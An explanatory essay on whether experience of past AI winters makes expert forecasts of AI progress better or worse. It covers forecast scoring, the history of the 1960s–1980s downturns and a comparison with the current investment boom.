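# Do memories of past AI winters make expert forecasts of AI progress better or worse?

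## What an AI winter is, and how to tell a good forecast from a bad one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what otherwise takes human thought. Since its founding in 1956, the field has gone through booms, which drew in money and talent, and downturns, when much of both left. An AI winter is a severe downturn, lasting years, in which funding and interest fall sharply after a boom. The best-known one began in the late 1980s. Some people who worked in the field then still make forecasts about it, and observers disagree about whether the experience improves their forecasts.

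One side holds that veterans of past AI booms recognize the same pattern today. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares the current boom in large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that learn from huge quantities of text) with the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Senator finds little awareness of the earlier busts among today's researchers and concludes from the 1980s that they should be careful about what they claim. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had encountered a blunter argument that because people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well.

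The other side holds that veterans of past AI winters expect a repeat of them, when they should remember how often people have underrated AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* says that most people dismissed language models until recently, and attributes the repeated underestimates to "exponential blindness", the difficulty people have in grasping how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying. But that would explain a newcomer's underestimates as well as a veteran's. The case against veterans also requires that remembering a bust makes the blindness worse, and the underestimates alone are no evidence for that.

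### Booms and downturns since 1956

The field of AI dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Hopes ran high until about 1973, although the US government had already stopped funding machine translation after a critical report in 1966. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile report for a British research council. Britain then withdrew its support for AI at all but two universities, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, cut back at around the same time. Expert systems brought the money back, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. By then the bust had begun. DARPA gave up its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM. The expert-systems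 industry collapsed in the 1990s. AI revived with advances in computer vision in 2012 and the transformer, a new neural network design, in 2017. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Senator.

Historians agree that there was an AI winter in the late 1980s, but they agree on little else about the timing of AI winters. Senator gives the usual account, in which the first winter lasted from the mid-1970s to 1980. Muehlhauser found one standard textbook that dates the loss of optimism from 1966, and a history by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson that calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Haigh goes furthest in an earlier column from December 2023, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, which reports that the main American society for AI enthusiasts grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by the middle of 1978, supposedly the worst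 years. Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered, but says the field around them grew.

The end of the later winter is just as uncertain. Senator dates it to the mid-1990s. Haigh describes a slump of two decades, and points out that in 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak. The slump may not have been worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Any estimate of how often AI booms end badly therefore rests on one or two winters, depending on the historian.

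Part of the trouble is that writers mean different things by "AI winter". The phrase comes from a forecast. In 1984, at a conference panel on "The Dark Ages of AI", Drew McDermott of Yale sketched a worst case in which government projects fail, start-ups close, companies lose interest and researchers rename their work to get any money. McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. Senator's description is close to McDermott's. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND, define a winter as a dormant period when research advances slow, and leave money out of the definition. *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead counts any fall of at least half in the world's annual AI investment as a winter.

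### Capability, funding and adoption

These definitions differ because "the future of AI" covers at least three subjects, and memories of the 1980s may be a good guide to only some of them.

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date. The usual target in surveys is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 when HLMI would arrive. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median from a survey one year before.

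A funding forecast is about money or interest. The business consultant Stringham (2026) reports in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* that 52 percent of fund managers in a November 2026 Bank of America survey thought at least one of the biggest suppliers of AI infrastructure would announce a spending cut within six months. The outcome will be known by about May 2027. The 52 percent is the share of managers who expected a cut, not a probability that any of them gave, and a manager who thought a cut barely more likely than not counts the same as one who was certain.

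An adoption forecast predicts how widely people will use AI and for what. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, made one in 1960 alongside a much more famous capability forecast. Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be *capable* of doing any work a man can do. But he thought economics would determine what work people actually did by then, and that they would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser, who tracked down the passage, points out that later writers usually quote only the capability forecast.

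The three can move in different directions. In the comments on *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, its author conceded that investment might halve and "transformative" AI, the kind that would remake the economy, might still arrive within five years. Something milder happened after the 1980s. Rule-based processing, the core of the expert system, went into Oracle and other database products, and companies kept using it without calling it AI. Researchers on neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, kept working through the slump under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Someone who judged in 1990 that AI budgets would stay low for years was right, on Haigh's account, but would have been wrong to conclude that nothing important was under way. Under the RAND definition, however, "a winter is coming" is itself a capability forecast, and a collapse in share prices would do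 nothing to confirm it.

### Lived and transmitted memory

People who worked in AI during a downturn have lived memory of it, while those who know of it from teachers, books or the lore of the field have transmitted memory. The 1984 panel involved both. McDermott spoke of unease among researchers who had "been around more than the last four years or so", and the point of the panel was to pass that unease on to newcomers.

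Not everyone who lived through an AI winter remembers a crash. The computer designer Danny Hillis arrived at MIT as a first-year student in 1974, when the supposed first winter was beginning, and recalled finding its AI laboratory in "explosive growth". The problems began to look harder to Hillis only some years later. Haigh studied computer science at Manchester in the early 1990s, during the second winter by any dating, and remembers four AI lecturers, a cluster of postdocs and funded doctoral students, and competent teaching. Neither sounds like someone whose expectations were reshaped by a crash. Second-hand memories are also skewed, because the people who write memoirs and give keynote speeches came mostly from the few laboratories that depended on DARPA and felt its cuts most.

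Any comparison of "veterans" with "newcomers" depends on when the winter ended, which is disputed. A researcher who finished a doctorate at 28 in 1987 is 67 in 2026, so if the winter ended in the mid-1990s, almost everyone who worked through it is near or past retirement. With that date, it is very hard to separate the effect of the memory from the effect of age. If the winter lasted two decades, someone who joined the field in 2005 and is now in their forties remembers it too.

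### Bias, calibration and score

A "better" forecast has three common definitions, and a forecaster can do well on one while failing another.

Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as dates that are usually too early. The argument from past hype is about this kind of error. A veteran who adds ten years to every date removes a bias if the field is still ten years too optimistic, but creates a new one if it no longer is. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked for bias in 352 AI researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones and judged them about right overall. Forecasts can be right overall and still contain large errors that cancel out. For example, forecasts that put half the milestones ten years too early and half ten years too late have no overall bias, but they are useless for planning.

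Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give 10% happen about one time in ten, and the events to which they give 70% happen about seven times in ten. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much, by giving every event the average rate for its kind, but such forecasts don't distinguish one case from another. Checking calibration also requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. The RAND report lists the shortage of these among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting, and nobody in 2026 can score a forecast for 2047. Vague wording makes checking even harder. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that the breakthroughs AI needed would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that the forecast is unlikely to be wrong but is also hard to use.

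The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. It is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. As an invented example, suppose two people forecast whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of next year. One, who remembers the 1980s, gives it a 10% chance, and the other gives it 40%.

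| Forecast | Score if AI reaches the milestone | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

On a single question, the cautious forecaster wins by 0.15 if progress stalls and loses by 0.45, three times as much, if it does not.

Over many such questions, which forecaster does better depends on how often the milestones arrive. If a fraction *q* of them do, the cautious forecaster averages 0.01 + 0.80*q* and the other averages 0.16 + 0.20*q*, so their scores are equal when *q* is 0.25. If four of twenty milestones arrive, the cautious forecaster does better, with 0.17 against 0.20, but if ten arrive, the other does better, with 0.26 against 0.41. In general, a forecaster who always answers *p* can expect to average (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term is the same for everybody, so the forecaster whose *p* is closer to *q* does better, whether cautious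 or bold. On a question such as "will AI investment halve by 2030?", the worried veteran gives the higher probability, and so does better when such events are common.

This is harder to apply to AI because forecasts of twenty milestones are far from twenty independent tests. A slowdown in research would delay most of the milestones together, and a boom would bring most of them forward. If a stall had a one-in-five chance of arriving in any given decade, a forecaster who allowed for it sensibly would still look too gloomy in four decades out of five. Scores from boom years alone will therefore tend to make forecasters who don't remember a winter, or who ignore it, look better than they are.

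### The test that would settle the question

The ideal study would put the same questions to AI researchers who remember an AI winter and to those who don't, collect probabilities with firm dates, and score the answers once those dates had passed. It would treat capability, funding and adoption separately. The wording would have to be identical for everyone, because small changes can move forecasts by years. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116, sixty-nine years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Differences of that size could easily hide an effect of memory.

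The study would separate the effects of memory and age by comparing people who worked in AI in the late 1980s with people of the same age who entered the field later, such as physicists who switched after 2012. The effect of secondhand memory is easier to isolate, because an experimenter could have a random half of the newcomers read a history of the expert-systems bust before they make their forecasts. The forecasts would also need to span at least one stall and one boom, which could take decades.

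No study appears to have done this, so the evidence for or against the veterans is partial. Large surveys such as the one by Grace and colleagues record what researchers expect, but most of the dates they give are still in the future. Tournaments are better for scoring forecasts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people spend four months forecasting catastrophic risks and related questions. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on politics and economics. These groups do not separate people by their experience or knowledge of AI winters, because an expert may have joined the field last year and a superforecaster may have read a good deal about the 1980s. Research on people who lived through financial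 crashes offers some evidence of how such a memory works, though they were not forecasting AI progress.

The rest of the evidence comes from the historical record of what researchers predicted after the first disappointments, and of who warned of a winter and when. It is the only evidence that includes a bust, but it is a haphazard sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in one much-used collection came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

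## What caused the earlier downturns, and what is misremembered about them

The usual explanation for AI's downturns is that researchers promised too much, failed to deliver and lost their sponsors' trust. That is largely true of the expert-systems collapse in the late 1980s. In the 1960s and 1970s, sponsors also had their own reasons for cutting funding, and some cut much less than people now remember.

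### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded machine translation research for about ten years, mostly to get Russian documents into English. They wanted advice on whether to continue, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee decided that the sponsors' motive was practical, so it asked whether machines would make translation better, faster or cheaper, rather than judging the work as basic science.

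ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) answered no, partly because the machines translated badly. In one test, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21 percent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. When a project at Georgetown University had people correct the machine output in 1962, the process took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

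The rest of the argument was about the market for translators, not the quality of the technology. The committee found that the government had no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 of them under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee questioned why anyone would spend large sums to mechanize a badly paid industry of fewer than 5,000 people. A researcher in 1960 who had perfectly forecast what translation programs could do would still have missed this half of the case against funding them.

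Later accounts exaggerate how much changed in 1966. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. *ALPAC* (Hutchins 1996), a thirtieth-anniversary retrospective, describes a more gradual decline. The Georgetown project had received no money since 1963, and projects at Harvard and two other universities had ended by 1964. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The committee's best-known figure, $20 million of government spending over ten years, included $59,000 for the committee itself and probably a good deal of computer equipment. Hutchins thinks American spending on translation research was nearer $12 million or $13 million. But he also holds that the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years and made an interest in machine translation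 almost shameful.

The committee wanted research on language to continue. In a statement printed with the report, Pierce asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centers. That was more than the government had been spending each year on machine translation, even by the committee's inflated figure. Pierce wrote the statement because reviewers feared that people would read the report in isolation and cut off both computational linguistics and machine translation. Researchers still remembered the report in 1984, when they held a panel called "When is the next ALPAC report due?" at a computational linguistics conference. But by 1996, according to Hutchins, people often forgot or misunderstood what the original report had said.

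### The Mansfield Amendment

The next setback in the usual story is a law from the Vietnam War years, when many Americans worried that the military had too much influence over universities. Section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), known as the Mansfield Amendment after Senator Mike Mansfield, barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Haigh dates such a law to 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, but Congress passed this one in November 1969. So the pressure on AI's main American sponsor began well before Lighthill wrote his report.

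At first the law cut very little. Mansfield asked Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to check how the Pentagon was applying it. According to GAO's June 1970 report, *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, the army, navy and air force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and rejected 434, which accounted for $8.8 million of that year's money, or about 2 percent. The navy, for example, gave up a 14-year study of tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough for the research to be relevant.

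ARPA (now DARPA) rejected none of its projects. Its director told Congress that the agency had already begun steering its research toward military uses in late 1967 and early 1968. The auditors suspected that ARPA had been lenient, since it had approved a project costing nearly $9.6 million to build computer tools for behavioral scientists.

ARPA did change how it managed its researchers. In the 1960s it had given large sums to a few well-connected laboratories without competitive review or any commitment to specific results. From 1969, Lawrence Roberts, the new head of its computing office, ran AI as a formal program with its own budget line, and the new law required him to justify the work by its military usefulness. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, finds that the flow of AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT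 and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". The laboratories had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results.

The clearest example of a funding cut was in speech recognition. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to building a system that could understand continuous speech, and he intended to fund another five years. HARPY, one of the systems from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to the targets and may have beaten them. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the systems, some of ARPA's own managers judged the program a failure, and the agency dropped the second phase. When ARPA returned to speech in 1984, it agreed on the tests with the researchers beforehand.

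Deeper cuts may have come later in the 1970s. The GAO's count covers only the first year of the law, and the National Research Council drew mainly on published accounts and interviews, with little from the agencies' own records.

### The Lighthill report

According to Haigh, who draws on work by the historian Jon Agar, Britain's Science Research Council decided to withdraw its funding from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI center, and then commissioned James Lighthill to justify the decision. Lighthill's scepticism was therefore partly a result of the council's wish to cut funding. In the popular version, the government withdrew its money because Lighthill, an eminent outsider, had examined AI and found it wanting.

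Lighthill, too, condemned only part of the field. He supported practical work on industrial automation and computer studies of how the brain works. He objected to the ambitious research that claimed to join the two in a new science of machine intelligence. Here the researchers' own promises did hurt them, because they had presented narrow achievements as steps toward general intelligence, and Lighthill only had to dispute that connection.

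The British cuts were real, and lasted until a program called Alvey restored the funding in the 1980s. It is much less certain that they spread to other countries. The usual story is that Lighthill prompted funders abroad to ask harder questions, but Haigh finds it unclear how an attack on one controversial laboratory could have caused an international collapse, or whether it did.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

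In Communications of the ACM, Haigh uses two sets of data to argue against a "first AI winter" in the 1970s. The first is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART's membership nearly tripled between 1973 and mid-1978, growing by about 23 percent a year. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART. The second is the frequency of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English-language books, which stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, the supposed golden age, and then grew steadily through the 1970s. Haigh suspects that the idea of a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries, including Wikipedia, than from historical research.

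SIGART's membership grew five- to sixfold from 1969 to 1978, but computer science as a whole was also growing very fast. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in the early 1970s and 15,121 a decade later, about six times as many, according to a later column by Haigh. AI was therefore keeping pace with computer science, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse of interest but doesn't suggest a special boom.

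Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field throughout, did see these years as a boom. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Nilsson accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for basic research, but holds that the promise of important applications kept overall funding up, from industry as well as government. Whether researchers remembered the late 1970s as a good or bad time could therefore depend on whether they were building expert systems or trying to understand intelligence in general.

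The best argument for the usual story is that a winter is a loss of funding, which membership lists don't measure. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together, and most of it went to MIT and Stanford. Cuts at a few places could therefore have shrunk the world's AI budget even while thousands of people elsewhere were joining SIGART. British laboratories and the speech program certainly lost their funding, and ARPA's money for the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute ran out. Research on neural networks had lost nearly all its support after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that the simplest networks could not learn certain patterns.

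Yearly totals of AI spending would settle the question, but neither side bases its argument on them. The available evidence suggests that basic research suffered in the 1970s at some famous laboratories and in Britain, while the rest of the field grew. The downturn after 1987 was much more severe.

### Two famous predictions

The idea that AI researchers brought the downturns on themselves rests in large part on a few spectacular predictions. Two of the most famous are often quoted misleadingly.

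People usually quote Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" without his remarks about comparative advantage. Muehlhauser takes those remarks as a reason to doubt that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence. That reason is weaker than it looks, because people can have a comparative advantage in driving an earth-mover even if machines drive earth-movers better, so long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. Another passage from 1960, which Haigh quotes, also weighs against Muehlhauser's doubt. In it, Simon expected that in "much less than 25 years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for every human function in organizations. The context shows that Simon wasn't predicting machines would take all the jobs, but his forecast of what they would be able to do was still badly wrong.

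Minsky may never have made the other prediction. In 1970 Life magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, the robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who helped build the robot, said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach.

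Minsky was still an optimist. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Nobody disputes that quotation, and that forecast also failed, though it allowed decades rather than years. In the 1990s, Minsky remembered agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky holding that view dates from 1981. He may already have held it in 1970, or he may have misremembered when he became more cautious.

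In another authentic example of overconfidence, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and taking over the hardest problems in science. But most early AI papers gave no dates for such advances, and some forecasts were more modest. Around 1960, a study group for the US Air Force estimated that machines could not do much militarily important thinking on their own until 1980. Read on their own, the period's best-known quotations make its researchers seem more uniformly overconfident than they were.

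### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

The promise of the 1980s boom was that companies could copy the judgment of their best specialists into software, a narrower goal than human-level intelligence. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, turned their answers into if-then rules, and loaded the rules into a program that drew conclusions from them. When the program got a test case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the mistake and asked the specialist how to correct it.

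The showpiece was XCON, which worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system were saving it more than $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and estimated its own savings at about $10 million. Senator gives a typical estimate of $1 billion for investment in expert systems in 1985. One founder remembered that a new company seemed to appear every week, and by 1988 the AI industry had hundreds of them.

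Governments added to the boom for reasons that had little to do with how well the programs worked. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to create expert systems and co-founded three companies in the field, campaigned to persuade Americans that the project was a major economic threat. Britain and the European Community started programs of their own. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Galanos describes in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* as a ten-year, $1 billion plan. It rested on the assumption that expert systems, computer vision and language programs would be ready for large-scale use as soon as computers became fast enough.

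Upkeep was one of the main problems with expert systems, which were supposed to replace scarce human experts. The programs could not learn, so people had to keep rewriting the rules as businesses changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, as Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM. Few other companies could afford that, especially as a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

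The programs were also brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable as soon as a case fell near or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. Even when they worked, they often did only a small part of someone's job. A program that diagnosed illnesses saved doctors little time, because doctors spend little of their day on diagnosis. The software companies made this worse by selling "shells", expert systems without the rules, when customers wanted the rules, which were the expensive part.

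AI hardware companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. These companies failed because Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and those workstations soon overtook Lisp machines at far lower cost. Lisp machines would probably have lost to them even if expert systems had performed as promised.

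DARPA's retreat also had several causes. Strategic Computing's work on speech went well, but other parts of the program disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. In 1989 planners drafted a second phase that replaced "machine intelligence" with "software" among the program's goals, but this phase never went ahead, and DARPA moved its attention to high-performance computing. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, the program's historians, judge that it failed as a whole, but that many of the technologies it funded ended up in cars, consumer electronics and medical devices.

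The collapse is sometimes remembered as more sudden and complete than it was. The four best-known expert-system firms have all gone, but each lasted until at least 1998. A British company bought Carnegie Group that year, and Inference Corporation lasted until 1999. Teknowledge ceased to operate between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. Customers also kept using the technology, so the fall in revenue was a poor measure of use. A 1997 review, cited by the National Research Council, estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use, in a North American market worth about $250 million. The whole AI industry had been worth billions in 1988, though that figure also covers robots, vision systems and special hardware.

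Interest in AI fell far, and for longer than is usually described. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. From 1995 to 2010, every Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, went to people outside AI. Haigh describes a two-decade slump based on this evidence. If attendance is a fair guide, interest was still falling in the mid-1990s, when, according to Senator, the winter ended.

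Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, so there were fewer openings for doctoral students and postdocs. Researchers who left because they couldn't find a position are not among the veterans whose forecasts people now discuss. The field's surviving memories of the winter therefore come mostly from people whose careers got through it, and they may take it more lightly than those who left would.

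### Capabilities during the slump

Progress in AI continued after the funding fell. In 1986, the year conference attendance peaked, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, a way of training neural networks with several layers. The method compares a network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to adjust each connection according to its share of the error. Bell Labs used it to train networks to read handwritten digits, at first in ZIP codes, and in 1996 its system went into commercial check-reading machines. Today's language models learn by the same basic method.

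Speech recognition improved even more visibly. Researchers at IBM calculated how likely each word was to follow another, having given up trying to program a computer with knowledge of grammar and meaning. They used huge quantities of text, including 100 million words that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the same statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon and IBM, founded Dragon Systems in 1982. The figures in this table come from the National Research Council and, for 1984, from Haigh.

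| Date | System | Vocabulary | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | IBM, on a mainframe | 1,000 words | About an hour for each sentence |
| 1984 | IBM, on a mainframe | 5,000 words | Overnight for each sentence |
| 1988 | Dragon, on a personal computer | 8,000 words | Speaker must pause between words |
| 1990 | Dragon, on a personal computer | 5,000 words | Continuous speech, demonstration only |
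| 1997 | Dragon NaturallySpeaking, on sale to the public | 23,000 words | Continuous speech |

Most of this progress, and a good deal more, came during the winter, whichever dates are used for it. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a book on Bayesian networks, which gave programs a consistent way to reason with uncertain evidence. IBM extended its statistical methods to translation in the late 1980s, with results that Haigh calls spectacular. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, so his forecast came true thirty years late, in the middle of the slump Haigh describes.

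Much of this progress was easy to miss because neural-network researchers and others worked under other names. IBM, for example, did not regard its speech research as AI. Anyone who judged the technology by the reputation of "artificial intelligence" would have thought it far more stagnant than it was.

Specific abilities such as reading digits and taking dictation, then, kept improving through the funding winter, while progress toward general intelligence came closer to stalling. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that AI had retreated into "specialized subproblems" and that nobody talked about replicating the full range of human intelligence any more. Cyc, the largest attempt to build a machine with common sense, set out in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge by hand. It continued through the winter but never achieved its aim.

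The successes came largely where someone was still paying, so the record doesn't show that AI can progress without money. DARPA paid for speech research from 1984 into the late 1990s, including contracts with Dragon, and Bell Labs and IBM were rich companies with their own reasons to continue. Where funding did disappear, the loss may have done lasting harm. Hutchins blames the ALPAC report for damaging American work on multilingual language processing while Europe and Japan moved ahead.

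Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, probably in part because they lacked support. But backpropagation also needed far more computing power and training data than most researchers had. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students matched, in a few months, a speech-recognition system that one of the world's largest companies had been developing for more than a decade. Bigger AI grants in 1990 would have kept more people working on neural networks, but could not have given them computers as powerful as those of 2009.

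## How the present boom resembles the earlier ones and how it differs

Investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985, or roughly 0.02 percent of American economic output. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that current American spending on data centers and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of output. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, but the part above the 2015 to 2022 trend is still 1.3 percent of output. Relative to the economy, the present boom is therefore some fifty to a hundred times as large as the expert systems boom.

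Most of what went wrong in the earlier downturns could go wrong again, but several of those problems would now do much more harm to investors than to the technology.

### Dependence on a few funders

In the 1960s and 1970s, a handful of officials at ARPA could decide what happened to America's leading AI laboratories. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle now have a similar influence. The research group Epoch AI estimates they held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Their capital spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $241 billion in 2024 and an estimated $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. For 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported a Wall Street consensus of about $730 billion in July, while Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing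 the AI Buildout*, expected more than $800 billion.

These companies have more reason to persist than DARPA had, because they use the data centers themselves and rent them to paying customers. Until recently they could pay for the data centers out of their own earnings. But Epoch AI finds that their capital spending has grown by about 70 percent a year since the spring of 2023, while the cash from their operations has grown by only 23 percent a year. On those trends, spending overtook cash around the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reported that Amazon had about $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from $26 billion a year earlier. All five companies are still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its working life. But to keep raising their spending, they will have to run down savings, sell shares or borrow.

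Much of the borrowing is indirect. Van Nieuwerburgh describes separate companies that raise the money for a data center and repay it from rent. Lenders accept this because a large technology company has signed a long lease. The technology company's own debts can then look low even though the data center carries a great deal, and outsiders find it hard to tell who would lose money if demand for AI fell short.

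A large part of that demand comes from two customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic has told regulators of $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, a newsletter article (Parekh, 2026), puts the commitments of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, at about $750 billion. Some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less. These minimums make a sudden halt less likely than when AI depended on an agency's yearly budget, but if either customer failed, its suppliers and their lenders would all suffer at once.

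### Promises ahead of delivery

The AI laboratories of the 2020s have sold far more than the expert-systems companies did. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. By the end of October, Anthropic alone had reached about $81 billion, and Parekh put OpenAI at about $70 billion in November. Annualized figures overstate what a fast-growing company has already earned, and Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. That is still more than the whole AI industry earned in a typical year of the 1980s. More than a billion people now use AI, while expert systems were mostly tools for specialists inside companies.

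Clear gains in productivity have yet to appear. Furman sees signs of them but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly finished in June 2026, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that the effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A tool that most firms barely use cannot raise national productivity much, however good it is, so these results are a poor guide to what the systems can do.

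Productivity gains matter a good deal to investors. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) reports an estimate that productivity may have to nearly triple for about $1 trillion of spending to pay off. This economic promise is now the one furthest from being met, whereas in the 1980s customers could see the shortfall in the programs themselves.

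### Brittle products and the cost of upkeep

Today's AI systems are still unreliable. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on real tasks from its staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

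But each expert system was useless outside its own subject. XCON, which configured DEC's computers, could not diagnose a patient. Language models come from one general method, training a very large neural network on examples, and people use the same model for very different work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25 percent of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged help from AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge language models. An acknowledgment shows only that the researchers found the model worth using, and they may have had to correct it often. The acknowledgments are still evidence that language models have a much wider range of uses than XCON had.

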